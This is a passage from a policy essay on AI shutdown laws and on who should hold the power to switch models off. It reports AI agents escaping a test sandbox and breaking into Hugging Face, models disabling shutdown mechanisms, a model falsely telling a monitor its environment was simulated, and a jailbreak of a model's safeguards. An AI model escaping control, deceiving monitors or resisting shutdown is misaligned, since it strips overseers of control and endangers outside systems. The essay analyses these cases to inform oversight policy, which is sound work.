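| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Proposed | Would require kill switches and let the Department of Homeland Security order their use |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Proposed | Would require kill switches but leave their use to companies |
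| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Would have required developers and some data centres to have a shutdown capability |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted, applies from December 2027 | Requires a way for users to stop high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force since August 2026 | Lets the European Commission have a general-purpose model withdrawn or recalled |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | In force | Lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations of almost any kind |
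| China's generative AI measures | In force since 2023 | Let regulators suspend a public AI service |

### The power the US government has already used

The US government has already caused one shutdown, using a law meant for another purpose. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the order barred access by any foreign national, including those in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), and public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30.

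US export rules restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and technology to foreigners. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as an export. Lawyers dispute whether letting someone use a model transfers anything the rules control, since the user receives answers and the weights stay on the developer's computers.

Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog is more doubtful. One argument for the order is that a foreign user could collect enough of the model's answers to train an imitation of it, a technique called distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where an expert can sometimes work out a program's design from the version a computer runs, but only with a lot of labour. That possibility alone does not make sharing the program a controlled "release" of its design, and the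 essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not be enough to establish a controlled release either.

Rozenshtein has also suggested that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a regulated item. This avoids the first problem, because the user does receive the answer. But the letter named the two models and did not mention individual answers or identify the regulated items they might help to develop. The objection seems strong against the order as Commerce wrote it, though a narrower order might survive it. The government has not published the full directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so outsiders can't fully assess its reasoning.

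Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor way to shut down an agent, because the rules restrict who may receive a technology and were not written to stop a machine that is already doing harm. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an agent run by an American company on American computers could have kept running.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, a new power to order a shutdown.

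A company would have duties under the bill only if it met three conditions. It must operate a covered AI technology, or a system that contains one. It must offer that technology to others, for example as an online service. It and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A technology is covered only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices.

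The shop with the refund agent would have no duties, but the developer of the agent's model probably would have some. A cloud company that earns $500 million from hosting someone else's model might too, because the definition depends on who operates the technology, not who trained it.

Both thresholds leave room for dispute. At $2 an hour for each chip, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about seven months. If the price falls to $1, the same training run costs $50 million, and a model that was above the threshold may fall below it without being any less dangerous.

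The revenue test could matter more. It depends on what a company earned in the previous year from "such technology", and a model released this March earned nothing last year. If each model counts as a separate technology, the newest models would be exempt until at least the following January. If the phrase means a company's whole line of models, new models would not get this exemption. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, and could use those updates to settle both questions. The Secretary would also have to consider how a company makes its weights available, which might eventually bring in some open-weight models that the present wording leaves out.

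Covered companies would have to be technically able to do four things:

- stop inference, so that the model produces no more output
- end users' access to the model
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the technology down

The bill sets no time limit for any of these and does not require companies to practise them. A rule could add both requirements. OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin shutting its agents down and ten days to find the last version of the model, yet it could have argued in July that it was able to shut them down, since it eventually did.

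The Secretary must also consider requiring a graduated response, starting when there is credible evidence that an incident may happen. The bill lists the usual steps from slowing to shutdown, as well as moving whatever depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Having that replacement may determine whether a shutdown is tolerable. If the refund agent's developer can switch the shop to last year's model, the shop can keep answering its customers.

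### The four kinds of incident

Officials could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". The bill defines four kinds:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the technology down.
2. The technology does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. The technology conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
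4. A loss-of-control scenario occurs, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The second definition is hard to meet, while the fourth is very easy to meet and does not require any harm. The bill gives examples of loss of control, such as a system changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its own weights, but these only illustrate the definition. If a customer's message tricked the refund agent into refunding every order that month, the agent would be pursuing a goal that neither the shop nor the developer intended. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is a loss-of-control scenario, and a developer that learned of it would have 15 days to report it.

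Developers might have to report thousands of minor failures, which would make the serious ones harder to find. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Shutting down a model with millions of users over a few hundred kettles could not reasonably meet that test. Still, the fourth definition would be better if it covered only failures that cause serious harm or could easily have done so.

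### How an order would work

If the Secretary decides, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary can issue an order immediately. The company must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as it can how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance itself through an audit, the system's data or a site visit. The Secretary must also report to Congress.

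Preserving the weights is useful because investigators may need to run the model again to find out what went wrong. It also means an order would normally stop a model without destroying it, so a mistaken shutdown could be reversed, though it would still cause losses.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, and nothing in the bill clearly takes that power away.

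This arrangement makes sense in an emergency, when a week is too long to wait. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it. A company that fixed the fault on the second day would have to persuade the Secretary or a court to end the order. An order that lapsed after, say, 14 days unless the Secretary renewed it would take effect just as quickly and be harder to misuse.

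### Whether the fines would be large enough

The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, the larger fine is crushing, because 25 days of it would equal a full year's revenue from the model. For the largest developers it may not be. A model brings in more than $20 million a day if its annual revenue exceeds

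$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion

Above that level, a company could take in more by keeping the model running than it would pay in fines. Only part of that revenue would be profit, though, and few companies would openly defy a national security order to protect a week's sales. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an injunction. A company that ignores an injunction risks contempt of court, which is probably a stronger threat than the fine.

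The fines would also come late, because the Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance for a hearing. The bill also excuses a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period is reasonable for a late form or a broken reporting tool, but read literally, it would also cover a kill switch that failed during an emergency, if the company repaired it in time. Congress could fix this by limiting the grace period to defects discovered before anyone needs the switch.

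### Would the bill have applied to the Hugging Face break-in?

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites the recent Hugging Face break-in and the capabilities that led Commerce to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind both, but the bill's text fits neither case well.

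The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because developers test whether models will sabotage a shutdown or hide what they can do. Without the exclusion, every test that found such behavior would be a covered incident, and developers might test less.

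But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this mismatch and quotes OpenAI's statement that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation".

A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that nobody controlled the environment once the models were on another company's servers. OpenAI also said, as CFO Dive reported, that its models had escaped a "sandboxed testing environment". OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and that the agents were still working on their test tasks when they attacked. Either side might win, and officials should not have to settle such a question while an attack is under way.

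The company's second defence would be that the bill applies to technology a company offers to others, while the main model in the attack was an unreleased research model that had earned nothing. If the sponsors are right, a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, but a model released in 2026 would have had no revenue in 2025. So on a strict reading, the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have triggered the bill.

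The dates help explain this. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, but the draft that Lieu's office published is stamped July 13, eight days before the disclosure. The sponsors had probably written the bill's definitions with other cases in mind.

Anthropic's incidents raise the same difficulty because they too happened during evaluations. These models did not have to break out of a sandbox, so it is harder to argue that the test had ended. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished, nonetheless treats the incidents as warning shots and a reason for kill switches.

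The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic would have failed for a different reason. The Secretary could act only on an incident that "has occurred", and Lieu's office describes the concern as the models' hacking ability, which is not an incident. Unless the government knew of an incident that it has not made public, the bill would have given it no power to order the shutdown in June.

The requirement that an incident has already occurred is a less serious weakness than it looks, because the fourth definition is broad enough to include events short of a disaster. If the bill did not exclude testing, the agents' forbidden internet access in May would already have been a loss-of-control scenario, more than six weeks before the break-in. It would then have mattered when the government found out, since the bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

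| When OpenAI might count as aware | Report due | What was happening by then |
|---|---|---|
| May 26, when agents had reached the internet and a team was noticing | June 10 | The break-in was a month away |
| June 27, when responders investigated an alert and let the run continue | July 12 | Agents were inside Hugging Face |
| July 5, when responders found the break-in at the package service | July 20 | The break-in had been over for a week |

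Only the first of these dates would have given officials time to act, and the leaders who later handled OpenAI's response did not know on that date how significant the findings were. So 15 days is too long for an agent that is still running. A better rule would require a short notice within hours and a full report later. The exclusion for tests should cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. Developers could then still provoke their models freely, but would have to report when one reached somebody else's computer.

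### Where the bill stands, and its rivals

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress in January. If Congress doesn't, the bill expires and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would be in a stronger position then, because House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on November 18, and their party will control the House.

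The main rival bill in the Senate, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but leave the companies to decide when to use it. On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul thought Congress should understand the technology better first, and feared that an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

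Paul's objection has some force against a requirement without clear limits, but much less against the House bill, whose thresholds would exempt nearly every company that uses AI. The bill would not impose duties on a doctor's prescription software itself. But the software would stop working if it depended on a model that the government shut down, so some of the concern about medicine remains.

Leaving the shutdown decision to companies avoids giving the government a power it might abuse. But a law that only required companies to have a shutdown switch would have changed little at OpenAI, whose staff were free to stop the agents on June 27 and chose not to. Such a law would help if a company wanted to stop an agent and otherwise couldn't, but not if the company misjudged the danger.

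Senator Bernie Sanders's Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act goes much further than either bill. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, it would ban systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running. This would avoid the need to catch a dangerous agent in time. But experiments have found that several released models sometimes disable a shutdown mechanism, so the ban's reach would depend on how often a model must do this to count as having the ability. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected neither of these bills to move, nor a third from Senator Josh Hawley.

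### California

California came close to requiring kill switches in August 2024, two years before Congress considered it, when the state legislature passed SB 1047. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself and every version derived from it, as long as the developer controlled them. An early draft lacked that condition, which alarmed developers of open-weight models because they could not have stopped other people's copies. The final text would also have required data centre operators to have a way to shut off everything a customer was running if that customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

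SB 1047 would have fitted the events of July 2026 better than the federal bill does. It had no revenue test and applied from the start of training, so it would have covered an unreleased model above the thresholds. Before training its research model, OpenAI would have needed a way to stop it quickly. The duty on data centres would also have helped in the Brown University scenario, where the developer does not control the machines.

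SB 1047 would not have given any official the power to order a shutdown. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer and asked a judge for an injunction, but getting one can take days even when the court treats the matter as urgent.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. His second point looks stronger now that cheap open-weight models can carry out long simulated attacks on company networks. Neither SB 1047 nor the federal bill would give anyone a way to stop those models. That is a reason to add other measures, but hardly a reason for the largest developers not to have a working shutdown switch.

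California's governor issued an executive order on AI in September 2026, and in November an expert panel revived the idea of giving the state authority to order a shutdown, in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The proposal is not law. A governor's executive order directs state agencies and generally can't impose new duties on private companies, so a standing shutdown power would need a statute.

The California Emergency Services Act gives the governor wide powers during a declared state of emergency, including the power to commandeer private property in return for payment. In principle, a governor might use this power to take control of a data centre. But the legislature wrote the act with fires and earthquakes in mind, and a developer could argue in court that it does not cover switching off a service with users around the world.

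That worldwide effect is the hardest problem for any state's power to order a shutdown. A California order could cut off an Ohio hospital's access to a model, though Ohio voters have no say in California's decision. But several leading developers have their headquarters in California, so a state official may be able to reach the right person faster than a federal official can.

Congress may also limit what states can do. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which in its introduced form would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Shutdown orders are not on that list, though a developer might argue that it covers an order based on a reported incident. Trahan later released a summary under which states could keep stronger protections,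 but no bill text had followed by late November. Lieu has said that federal rules should not prevent states from going further.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains two powers to stop AI, one in Article 14, which concerns the people who use a system, and one in Article 93, which concerns the company that makes the model.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure. The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much.

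The reference to a safe state makes the requirement more demanding. If an agent that screens job applicants has already scheduled 300 rejection emails, a button that ends its process but lets the emails go out arguably does not meet it.

Article 14 is not yet in force. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. The shop's refund agent would probably never fall under them, since handling refunds is not on the list of high-risk uses. The article ensures that the employer using the screening agent can stop it, but it leaves that decision to the employer and gives no official the power to order a shutdown.

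Under Article 93, by contrast, the European Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission does not have to wait for an incident, so it could act on evidence that a model is too good at hacking, which the American bill would not allow.

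The procedure suits cases that are not urgent, because Article 93 sets no deadline and has no emergency track. The Commission can first evaluate the model, then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and may accept binding promises instead of a withdrawal. A provider that ignores the Commission's request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The proposed American fine of $20 million a day would reach a similar size in about two weeks and keep growing.

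Withdrawing a model from the EU market also does not necessarily shut it down. If the refund agent's model runs in Virginia, the developer could comply by refusing European customers and keep serving everyone else. An escaped agent using the same model from an American server could continue attacking a hospital in Lyon. Recalling an open-weight model could stop the official downloads but would not retrieve copies that people already have.

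Article 93 might not have applied to OpenAI's research model either. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission could have acted against a released model that took part in the attack, but the attack would have ended long before the Commission finished its dialogue.

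### The United Kingdom and China

The UK government rejected an amendment on AI shutdown powers, so ministers must rely on more general laws, the broadest of which is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, ministers can make emergency regulations that ban an activity or let officials seize or destroy property. They can do so only if the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

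This could be a workable basis for switching off a British data centre, and its time limits are an advantage over the American bill. But no government used these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so officials have no experience with them. The act also doesn't require anyone to build a switch in advance. Ministers could order a data centre to stop one customer's agent within the hour, but its staff might have no way to do so without turning off the whole building. Many of the models that British companies use run abroad, where the regulations would have no force.

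In 2021, a Chinese government advisory committee published ethical norms that state the principle of human control more directly than any of these laws. Under the norms, people have the right to stop an AI system at any time, and AI must always remain under human control. The norms are guidance and carry no penalties of their own.

China's binding rules deal mainly with what AI services produce and how people use them. Under the interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that finds illegal content must stop generating it, and one that finds a user breaking the law must warn, restrict or cut off that user and report the matter. If a company refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service and do not have to go to court first. This power is aimed at companies that break the rules, so it does not clearly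 cover an agent that escapes despite its developer's best efforts.

The Chinese measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The proposed American law and Article 93 of the EU's law leave a similar gap. Models can harm people outside the company before they are released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from inside a test, on a model that no customer had ever used. The gap is still understandable, because a model that nobody outside the company can use seems unlikely to hurt anyone outside it.

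## Who should hold the power to shut an AI system down?

The Commerce Department may have made a mistake on June 12, 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a flaw that, according to Anthropic, posed little danger. On June 27 OpenAI's staff could have stopped the company's agents but let them continue, and the agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later, before they were shut down. Giving officials more power to shut systems down might have prevented OpenAI's delay, but it would make mistaken shutdowns more likely.

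Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified. The answers depend on each other. An official who stops a model that thousands of hospitals use needs far more justification than a shop that stops its own refund agent.

### Who could decide

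The developer usually has the best information and the fastest controls. It holds the logs, knows how the model behaved in earlier tests, and can stop it without convincing anyone outside the company. But a developer loses revenue while a commercial model is off, and other people bear most of the harm if it stays on. Developers can also misjudge the danger when no sales are at stake, as OpenAI did with a test run in June.

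The deployer, the business that uses the agent, knows what the agent is supposed to do. The shop can recognise a wrongful refund that nobody at the developer would notice, and it can stop its own agent without affecting other businesses' agents. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. However, the shop knows only about its own agents, so if the same model starts misbehaving at 500 shops, each may see what looks like a small local fault. The shop's contract may also not let it stop part of a vendor's system, so TechTarget advises companies to consider such controls in their vendor contracts before any law requires them.

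A regulator could combine those 500 reports. It can also draw on secret intelligence, has no sales to lose, and can order a shutdown when a developer refuses. Its main weakness is political, because officials could use the power to punish a company they dislike. They might also overreact, since the public will blame them for a disaster they failed to stop but may never notice the harm from a needless shutdown.

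A judge is better protected from that pressure, hears both sides and has to give reasons. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation. But lawyers need time to prepare a case, and few judges can assess evidence about what a model might do. Courts therefore seem better suited to deciding whether a model should stay off than whether to turn it off in an emergency.

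Only an automatic system can act within seconds, and nobody can lobby it. Apart from false alarms, its main weakness is that it can make the same mistakes as the model it is supposed to stop. For example, Mythos 5 wrongly claimed that its environment was simulated, and Anthropic's monitor accepted the claim. If many companies used the same monitor, one such error could leave harmful agents running at all of them, or shut down thousands of harmless ones at once.

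It makes more sense to divide the power to shut down an AI system according to how much a stop would interrupt than to give it all to one party. An automatic system can block one payment or pause one run, and the shop can turn off its own agent for any reason. The developer can suspend an account or a model. A regulator should be able to order any of these steps when the developer refuses or has misjudged the danger, and a court should have to approve keeping a widely used model off for more than a few days.

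### Abuse and due process

When the government publishes no standard for shutdowns, outsiders can't easily tell a justified order from an abusive one. The June order reached Anthropic three days after the company released the two models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and that in one case the model had also produced code that exploited a flaw.

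The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the letter. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Sacks described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on US-European relations.

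Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to assess the research, also concluded that the order harmed US cybersecurity.

The June order may have had a political motive. Earlier that year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its software be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves that the order was vindictive, and the government lifted it within three weeks. A published standard that applied to every developer would have helped outsiders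 check whether Anthropic had been singled out.

Some criticism came from people who want more oversight of AI. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a Transformer article by a writer who has backed several attempts at such oversight, called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

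Speech is also at risk. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and so endangers expression that the US Constitution protects. For example, a company that fears a shutdown might change what its model writes about the president. Fortune (2026) reported that when access to Fable 5 returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. The word could refer to resistance to hackers or to political loyalty.

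The rules remained unclear after the order ended. In October, Conner pointed out that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...*, 2026).

### How far the House bill answers these worries

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that clear authority is better than improvised export controls. Their bill at least partly answers Klaassen and Frazier's questions. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown, but only a listed kind of incident would justify an order. Rep. Ted Lieu's office emphasises that the response would match the severity of the incident and that companies would preserve records so that people can learn from failures.

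The bill's proportionality test omits an important factor, the harm that an emergency order might itself do. The U.S. House of Representatives text directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but does not repeat this for emergency orders. A court might decide that proportionality includes the harm from stopping a system, but Congress could settle the matter by adding a line to the bill.

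Review after a shutdown may come too late to help the company. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, and a court could easily take longer to rule. A ruling can still discourage future abuse if judges and legislators can examine the evidence. But the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary's report to Congress, and it exempts from public-records laws the nonpublic information that companies submit. Some secrecy is necessary, since details of a working attack could help others repeat it. A short public statement of reasons within a few days would reveal much less and make a vindictive order harder to hide.

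### The cost of stopping a model by mistake

A mistaken shutdown does more harm as organisations hand over more of their work to AI systems. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort 1,200 referrals a day by urgency. If the model is shut down and a nurse needs ten minutes to sort each referral, the hospital must find 200 hours of nursing time a day, or urgent cases will wait among the routine ones. A bank that loses its fraud checks must either let suspicious payments through or hold up legitimate ones. The backlog may also last much longer than the shutdown. A benefits office whose system can handle 10% more claims than arrive each day would need 180 days to clear the backlog from an 18-day shutdown.

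The June shutdown was a mild test, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and few organisations could have come to depend on the two new ones in three days. Even so, CEPA argues that it mainly hurt defenders, who use such models to find and fix flaws. The government seems to have recognised the problem, since GovConWire reports that Mythos 5 came back first for a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

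Some critics think a compulsory switch would be dangerous. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that the switch would build a point of failure into banks, power grids and water systems that rely on AI agents. The Clipper Chip was an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A serious flaw in that access mechanism came to light in 1994.

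The comparison is weak for models that run on a developer's own computers. Anthropic could already switch its models off within hours, and the bill directs orders to the company without giving officials a way to switch the models off themselves. The danger of an attacker taking over the developer's controls is real, but it exists without the bill. The critics have a stronger argument about trust abroad. After June, a foreign hospital has good reason to ask what it would do if the US government cut off its model without warning.

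Fallback systems reduce the disruption a shutdown causes. The simplest is an older model from the same developer. When Fable 5's safety filter blocks a request, Anthropic now sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, and a hospital could similarly switch to an older model if it lost access to its main one. This fails if the shutdown order covers the developer's whole service, so the hospital also needs a second supplier, preferably one that uses a different cloud company.

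Some tasks don't need a model. A bank could fall back on a fixed rule, such as delaying any payment above $5,000 to a new recipient. Other work has to go back to people, who need to know how to do it. McEachran advises organisations to have a plan for a shutdown, but an untested plan may not work. A hospital could test its plan by turning its model off for one quiet morning every few months, when it could still turn the model back on if something broke.

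### When a shutdown is worth its cost

An official who has to decide quickly can compare the expected benefit of a shutdown with its cost. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, e the share of the harm that a shutdown would prevent, H the harm, and C the cost of stopping. A shutdown is worthwhile if

p × e × H > C

so p has to be greater than C / (e × H). Suppose H is $100 billion, C is $1 billion and a shutdown would prevent half the harm. The threshold is then

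1 / (0.5 × 100) = 2%

An official who always acted at exactly this threshold would be wrong 49 times out of 50 and still break even. The threshold rises quickly if the switch works poorly:

| Share of the harm a shutdown prevents | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | Never worthwhile |

If Anthropic's tests were right, the June order belongs near the bottom of this table, because attackers could have done the same thing with another model. The government may have feared that the bypass would unlock more of Fable 5's abilities, a possibility that was harder to rule out on June 12 than after two weeks of testing.

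False alarms matter because they lower p. In the earlier example of a monitor watching a million actions a day, only about 0.9% of alarms were real, so an alarm alone would not justify a shutdown at the 2% threshold. But a second, independent sign would be enough if it were just over twice as likely when the threat is real as when it is not.

Frequent needless shutdowns also raise the threshold over time. Organisations might move to open-weight models that no one else can switch off, and agents using them would keep running through the next shutdown. If this cut e from 50% to 10%, officials would need to be five times as sure before acting.

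The 2% threshold applies only if the alternative to a shutdown is doing nothing. Suppose officials could instead disable the model's ability to run code, which would cost $20 million and prevent 40% of the harm. That would be worthwhile if p were above 0.05%. Going on to a full shutdown would cost another $980 million and prevent only another 10% of the harm, so it would be worthwhile only if p were above 9.8%. The best argument for a graduated response is that officials can act early, on weak evidence, without cutting off every user. Fallback systems that reduced C to $200 million would similarly lower the original threshold from 2% to 0.4%.

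The rule is easy to manipulate, since nobody can measure p or H well. An official who puts H at $10 trillion can justify a shutdown when p is 0.02%. A developer that bears the full cost of stopping but expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm would wait until p reached 20%. Whoever decides should therefore record all four numbers at the time, and someone independent should check them afterwards.

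### What should trigger an order

Deaths and economic damage are the clearest triggers in the House bill. People can usually agree that deaths have occurred, though not always that a model caused them, and adding up economic damage may take weeks. By then a shutdown can prevent less, because much of the harm has already happened. At Hugging Face, officials relying on the economic damage trigger would still have been waiting for an estimate long after the agents had finished.

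Concealment, another of the bill's triggers, can happen before anyone gets hurt. FindLaw asks how anyone would detect it if models became very good at it. Developers could also dispute most cases, because a model that leaves something out of its written reasoning may be hiding it or just writing less.

Suppose 1% of the models that inspectors examine are dangerous, and the inspectors find signs of concealment in 60% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. The probability that a model with such signs is dangerous is

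(0.6 × 1%) / (0.6 × 1% + 0.1 × 99%) ≈ 5.7%

With the costs in the earlier example, this would justify disabling a capability but not going on to a full shutdown.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for misuse by people. It scores a way around a model's safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would add little to existing tools and so score low on that measure. Such a scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about. But the companies that would face the orders are writing it, and it does not cover agents that cause harm without being misused.

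For agents, the best triggers are events that an outsider can verify and usually come before serious harm. These include an agent entering a computer that its operator has no right to use, a developer losing track of a copy of its model, and an attempted shutdown that fails. A failed shutdown may have an innocent technical cause, but it still means people have lost a control they may soon need. Signs of concealment could be grounds for officials to preserve records, send in inspectors and restrict a capability. A verified break-in could justify suspending the model involved. If that did not work, officials could go directly to the cloud company or the data centre.

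## What makes developers keep their safety promises?

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic promised to set limits on the risks they would accept. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The commitments were voluntary. Each company chose its own limits, and no outside body had the power to check them or to punish a company that broke its promise.

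The companies put the details into documents usually called safety frameworks. For a dangerous ability such as hacking, a framework describes how the company will test for it and lists the safeguards a model with that ability needs. This is more useful than a general promise to be careful, because outsiders can compare what a company did with what it wrote.

Twenty-nine members of Congress made such a comparison in an August 2026 letter to OpenAI (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They wrote that in February OpenAI had released a model it rated as high risk for cybersecurity without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework prescribed. OpenAI's reason was that the model could not work on its own for long periods. But according to the letter, the company acknowledged that same month that it had no robust test for this ability. A framework needs a rule for such cases, and the cautious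 rule is to assume that a model has an ability until a good test shows otherwise.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. Critics thought Anthropic had abandoned its central promise when keeping it became expensive. The organisers of a November 2026 statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision.

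Anthropic's argument is serious, but it applies to almost any promise that is burdensome to keep, and the company already had competitors in 2023. The argument better supports rules that bind every developer at once.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

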